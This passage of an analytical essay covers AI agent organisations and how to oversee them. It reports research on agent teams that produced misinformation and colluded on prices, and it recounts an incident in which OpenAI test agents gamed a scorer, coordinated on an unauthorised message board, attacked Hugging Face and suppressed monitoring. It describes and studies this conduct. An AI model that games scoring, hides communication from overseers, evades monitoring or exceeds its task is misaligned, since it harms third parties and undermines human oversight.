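Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main reasons for the difference. The first was the division of work. A single agent saw the whole problem and considered the ethics explicitly. In a team, an agent with a broad role might raise concerns, but one that only had to forecast revenue or search the web usually just did that. If a manager left an ethical limit out of an agent's instructions, the limit tended to disappear from the work.

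In one of the news teams, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88 per cent of the team's top 50 recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The failure resembles General Motors' handling of its faulty ignition switch, where people in different departments each had part of the answer.

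The second reason was that objections had little effect. When an agent in a consultancy raised an ethical concern, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. When an agent works alone, its refusal ends the project, but a team can carry on without an objector, much as a company can replace an employee who refuses. Other agents added a caveat but still went along with a harmful plan, perhaps because their training had made them too accommodating towards colleagues.

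Reviewers did not help much either. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one news team, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and did not mention that the two conflicted. Shen and colleagues compare this behaviour to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists have found in groups of people.

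These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the scores, but the agents' choices support them. In 30 of 50 attempts at the news task, single agents combined an AI ranking with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out sensational headlines. Teams almost always relied on the AI ranking alone.

The researchers tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and the organisation's structure changed the scores only slightly. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. Even a few of them lowered a team's ethics score without a comparable gain for the business.

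### How far the result extends

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. A better model can therefore make a better-behaved organisation, but it doesn't always. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap didn't narrow.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. With Opus 4.5, teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in the car plant task and in a task about influencing an election. A regulator might care more about those proposals than about the average.

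The researchers found similarly large gaps with another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to format their emails correctly, so single agents usually did better work. When the researchers marked the GPT proposals against OpenAI's published principles instead of Anthropic's, they found a gap in only some tasks.

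All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Shen and colleagues also designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so we can't infer from the results how often AI organisations do harm in ordinary work. The results do show that testing a model by itself is not enough to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

### A shop with an AI chief executive

AI agents have also run a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In the first trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them things at a loss.

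Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. The chief executive set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But when the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money too.

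Jensen and Meckling described managers who spent the owners' money on themselves. These agents had no use for a better office, but they lost the owner money by trying to please customers. Supervision also failed for an unusual reason: the shopkeeper and its boss ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an employee suggested fixing the price of a large onion order months in advance, both agents eagerly agreed, and neither realised that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

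The business did begin to make money. Anthropic thinks that simply requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the chief executive did. Having a separate agent design T-shirts and other merchandise also worked well. So dividing the work helped the shop, although it had made Shen and colleagues' teams less ethical. But the evidence is weak, because Anthropic made many changes at around the same time and its employees were growing tired of haggling.

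*AutoVend* (2026) simulates a larger shop, in which an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days with 40,000 in starting cash and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Its instructions are to maximise its net assets, and they list fines for selling expired goods alongside rent and labour as things that reduce those assets. Harm to a customer who eats something expired therefore counts only as a fine, as it would for a company that cared only about the expected penalty.

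### Agents that set prices

An agent that runs a shop well could still harm the public by keeping prices too high. Companies can keep prices high without a secret agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product and a high price earns them a joint profit of *M* a month.

- A firm that keeps to the high price earns *M*/*n* every month. If it values £1 next month at *δ* pounds today, that income is worth *M* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).
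- A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns almost *M* for one month. The others then cut their prices, and nobody makes a profit.
- Keeping to the high price is therefore worthwhile if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms can sustain the high price if *δ*, the weight they give to future profits, is at least 0.5, but five firms need at least 0.8. Collusion should therefore be easiest when sellers are few and patient.

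AI agents based on language models, the technology behind chatbots, partly fit this pattern. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports how far patient agents raised prices above the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing its price alone. Two agents charged about 22 per cent more than that level, three 36 per cent, four 11 per cent and five 3 per cent. The simple model can't explain why three agents charged more than two. When a language model competed with a simpler program that learns by trial and error, the two failed to coordinate and prices fell towards the competitive level.

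*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that collusion is more likely when sellers can talk to each other in auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers. Oversight could reduce collusion, but agents under urgent pressure sometimes kept colluding. They weren't necessarily good at it, since sellers that colluded more often made less profit overall.

Replacing the agents may not help customers either. In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used GPT-6-Luna to run both firms in each of five simulated markets, where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. The firms colluded in three markets and charged more than the monopoly price in the other two. The researchers then ran three separate ten-period continuations of each colluding market, one with the same agents, one with a single agent replaced, and one with both replaced. Collusion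 held in all 30 periods with the same agents, in 9 of 30 with one new agent, and in 1 of 30 with two. But new agents started with prices above the monopoly level, so customers were no better off.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies for collusion between agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. Warning the agents in their instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a competitor that priced at random had the largest effect. The agents responded more to incentives and competition than to a warning, as companies often do.

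These are small simulated markets, and in practice people usually supervise software that sets prices. Still, the results make it less reassuring that an AI organisation would have to deal with equals, because equals protect the public only if they compete, and a few similar agents may learn to avoid competing.

### Competing for an audience

Competition can also make agents behave worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then measured what else changed:

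| Audience | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Voters | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3% |
| Social media users | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6% |

The increases occurred even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. This resembles Alchian's account of how a profitable practice spreads, except that training can change a model directly and does not depend on less successful firms going bankrupt. The largest figure is a percentage increase, so it does not show how common the problem was to begin with. If one post in a hundred contained disinformation before training, nearly three did afterwards.

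### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI formed something like an organisation without being asked to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate. Some of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission.

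Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of the agents using the board had joined the attack. Few companies could recruit and organise 700 people in three days, so the objection about speed does not apply here.

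OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. Like Wells Fargo's bankers, these agents had no honest way to meet their target, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. The score was a proxy for hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

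The agents also divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often split up and passed on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents agreed on signals for stopping work or vetoing a plan, though they sometimes duplicated effort or came into conflict.

Some agents ran experiments that helped the group but risked failing their own task. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, found this focus on the collective striking. People in large groups tend to leave such sacrifices to someone else. But the agents may have given up less than it seems, because recruiters sought out agents that had few resources left for their own task.

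In Shen and colleagues' teams, agents with narrow tasks often failed to consider the ethics at all. Division of labour can't explain why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents realised that what they were doing was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent quickly joined. They thought the research would be useful to the others, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the rest continued.

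The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that had found the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never appeared on it, so the figure does not show how the average agent would have behaved. The agents' written reasoning also may not reflect their real motives.

The investigation had limits too. The team spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say any important removals are marked. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have.

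## Overseeing AI-driven organisations

An AI-driven organisation usually still has human owners and managers, but each job it hands to software removes someone who might have refused an order, told a journalist about it, or worked slowly enough to give others time to object.

### What goes when the staff go

If about 18 per cent of people always refuse, as in the mouse experiment, a random group of eight has about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one who does. Eight copies of one AI model are less varied. If they always react alike, the chance that any of them refuses is about 18 per cent, the same as for a single individual. Real copies are somewhere in between, since at least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face while hundreds took part. Copying can also help, because a developer that teaches a model to refuse something teaches every copy at once.

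An agent could in principle report its employer, but developers are wary of this. Whistleblowing was one of the problems OpenAI and Anthropic looked for when they tested each other's models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. They have reason to worry, since an agent that misreads a spreadsheet might report an innocent customer to the police. But employees expose many corporate frauds, and a company whose bookkeeping agents never report anything has lost that check.

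Leaks then depend on the few people who remain. OpenAI told CNBC that it fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside safety evaluators (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, that fear would make the remaining staff less useful as a safeguard.

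Courts cannot imprison an AI agent, and deleting one is a deterrent only if the prospect of deletion changes how agents behave. Courts can still punish executives, but mostly for what they ordered or knew, and an executive who tells software to raise profits may know little about how it did so. Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegating a choice can shift the blame for it, which makes it convenient for executives to delegate to an AI agent.

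When an organisation makes decisions slowly, outsiders have time to react. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so it could easily have started and ended between a regulator's monthly meetings.

### Whether institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacing human workers with AI could weaken people's control over whole societies. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, and also without trying, because institutions need them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to run its offices, so it has a reason to build schools and tolerate demands for rights. It also relies on police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

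If AI systems do most of the work, the government can collect its taxes from AI companies and run its police force with software, so it loses less by mistreating citizens. Competition also pushes firms to put AI in charge, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, much as in Alchian's account of survival. The winners can spend their profits on lobbying for fewer restrictions. This can all happen without an AI system seeking power. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

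Nobody has observed such a society, so Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their taxpayers. The evidence from these states is disputed. Michael Ross argued in 2012 that oil had helped autocracies stay in power since about 1980, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

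The record also suggests that people are only weakly protected by a state's need for their work. Mao's government needed peasants to grow grain, and still took so much of it that millions starved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states which depended on people have done terrible things. They argue that such states eventually fail if they do not meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove even this limit.

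Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out conflict. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, and society puts up no serious opposition. But people act on what they expect, as depositors do when they hear that a bank may fail, so a backlash could begin long before AI replaces most workers. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide towards disaster is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a backlash has to succeed while strikes and votes can still force change, and that it may come too late or achieve too little.

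California offers an early test. It attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). So reliance on AI money has not yet made the state lenient. But Californians still do the work and elect the attorney general, so the case tests only the start of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

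### What becomes easier to check

DuPont's executives could meet without leaving much of a record. AI agents work through text and computer commands, which their owner can store in full, but reading everything is difficult. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI. If they had worked ten hours a day and read all of the material themselves, they would have had about nine seconds for each message or file. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

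Logs also need to be protected from the agents whose actions they record. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, as Bonta notes in his lawsuit (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

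AI agents are easier to test repeatedly than companies are. Nobody could rerun DuPont's 1984 meeting with a larger fine, but a tester can give an agent the same dilemma thousands of times and change one detail at a time. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million tasks, and it holds only if real work resembles the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very difficult to generalise much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from one model to several agents working together. An agent may also detect a test and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's cars did.

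Inspectors can also examine the AI model that makes the decisions, including how its behaviour changed during training and which behaviour the training rewarded. Auditors would have a similar advantage if they could see every version of Wells Fargo's bonus scheme and rerun a branch under each. Some researchers also look for signs of a model's goals in its internal calculations, though they can't yet identify those goals reliably.

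### Who could be liable

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim might sue whoever used it, the company that deployed it or the developer that trained it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show how hard it could be to choose. They imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant recruits more than a dozen copies of itself and several other companies' agents, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one decided to make the connection.

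California's case against OpenAI avoids this problem, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test. The state argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance and that OpenAI broke state unfair competition law by misleading people about its safeguards. The state doesn't have to prove that the agents intended anything. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the case yet.

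The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. It alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the two named defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it, would owe $400,000 between them, though a court might count far more violations. The state's other demands matter more. It wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

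### Companies run by software

Holding people liable for harm caused by AI agents may not be enough if nobody could reasonably have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but not the employee. They want the law to act on AI agents directly, through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp.

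Identifiable people would own the A-corp, and an AI manager would run it. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be taken to court. Each official action would carry a secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. The manager could delegate limited powers to other agents.

The scheme relies on agents needing money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. Paying damages would leave an A-corp with less of both, so its manager would avoid breaking the law and would share control only with agents it trusted. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. Garra's simulated markets provide a little evidence that AI agents respond to such incentives.

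An A-corp can't lose more than it owns, which weakens liability as a deterrent. Suppose an A-corp with £2 million could make £500,000 from a fraud that costs its victims £20 million, and courts catch one such fraud in ten. If it had to pay for the harm in full, its expected penalty would be £2 million, four times its gain. But it could pay only the £2.5 million it would then own, so its expected penalty is £250,000, half its gain. Compulsory insurance or liability for the owners would reduce this problem.

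Bankruptcy also removes only unprofitable A-corps, and harmful ones may be profitable. An agent can also do damage without a certificate, as when OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expected them to be most useful to criminals. Such companies could also register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require registration for access to American markets and to computing power. That would work on an A-corp that needs ordinary customers, but less well on one that makes its money from fraud.

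### Agents that obey the law

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed instead that developers build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would give these agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. Such agents would partly restore the check that human officials provide when they refuse unlawful orders, and this approach would not depend on catching an agent after it has broken the law.

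An agent has to know the law to follow it, and neither of the agents in Anthropic's shop realised that a contract to lock in the price of onions was illegal. Laws are also often vague, and different countries' laws conflict. More fundamentally, much of the harm in the record was legal, including much of the damage from American power stations and the grain procurement that starved Chinese villages. Law-following agents would help against fraud and hacking, but under a bad government they might enforce bad laws more reliably than people do.

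### Outside evaluators

For now, oversight of AI companies relies mainly on outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed such evaluators in his company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table shows their terms, as described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

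| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; it can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
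| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious investigations that no law required, but they fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.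 None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Apollo's new terms are better because they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

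Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

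Accounting has also had the problem of evaluators depending on the companies they evaluate. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it, and Congress later banned auditors from selling most such services to the listed companies they audit. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more honest after researchers stopped the plants from choosing and paying them. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Public funding would reduce evaluators' financial dependence on the companies, but the companies would still have to give them access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes its agreements with the American and British government testing bodies as voluntary.

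### Accords and audit laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It has four layers, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord*: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing.

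The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have done nothing, but the accord has no legal penalty for missing them.

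The same officials may have to promote and police the AI industry. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies, also helps to lead a federal task force meant to keep America ahead in AI, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

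Illinois state law goes further by making audits compulsory from 2028. But compulsory audits can achieve little if companies choose their own auditors, as they did in Gujarat. California's new register of AI auditors does not by itself change who chooses, but it could give a regulator the list of qualified firms it would need to assign auditors.

Under the voluntary arrangements, the company decides whether to halt a training run or a release. An evaluator can publish a warning and a board committee can insist on fixes, but the announced terms do not let any outsider order a halt. A judge could order one, though usually after the harm has occurred.

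### Two tests of self-regulation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace.

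The reasoning is coherent. If Anthropic paused alone, it would lose a great deal and might protect nobody, and Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic also changed the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are close stops applying just when keeping it would hurt the company, so regulators can't count on such promises in a race.

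The other test concerns disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The breach involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed news of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI announced on 21 July. The public therefore heard about the Australian breach at least three weeks after it happened.

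A delay like this can mean that a company failed to notice a breach or that it chose not to mention it. Better monitoring would help companies notice breaches, but getting them to disclose what they find requires a legal deadline. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the report goes to California, not to the foreign government whose data the agents took.

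### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, whose board later oversaw a profit-making subsidiary. In 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to resign unless he returned. Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) recounts that he was back in five days and that several of the directors who had opposed him left. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not make the removal last, and in this case the company's dependence on its employees worked against the board.

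In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. More than 50 Californian organisations petitioned against the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware told the board that the plan was subject to their review (Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*). In response, OpenAI dropped the plan. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the company, a public benefit corporation. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

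This is stronger than an ordinary benefit corporation, where only shareholders can complain. But the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began. Most of the Foundation's wealth was also in its stake of about 26 per cent in the company, worth roughly $130 billion. If stopping a release reduced the company's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $6.5 billion. O'Reilly objected to directors having stock options for the same reason. The two attorneys general have no such stake, and they did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than the nonprofit had seemed likely to do.

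### Evidence and analogy

Evidence from AI agents now directly supports some lessons from human organisations, including the dangers of impossible targets and divided work. But the evidence comes from a few models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other lessons transfer because they concern people, whose incentives have not changed. Auditors of AI companies still need an income, and employees who report a danger can still lose their jobs, so the findings about auditors' pay and rewards for whistleblowers should apply fairly directly. The claims that damages will deter an A-corp outside a small simulation, or that a government funded by AI companies will behave like an oil state, still rest on analogy.

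Researchers could test the lesson about auditors without waiting for a disaster. AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators at random to some training runs, and choose their own evaluators for the rest. A separate team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the randomly assigned evaluators reported more problems than the ones the companies chose, and the repeated tests confirmed those problems, that would be good evidence that AI companies should not choose their own evaluators.
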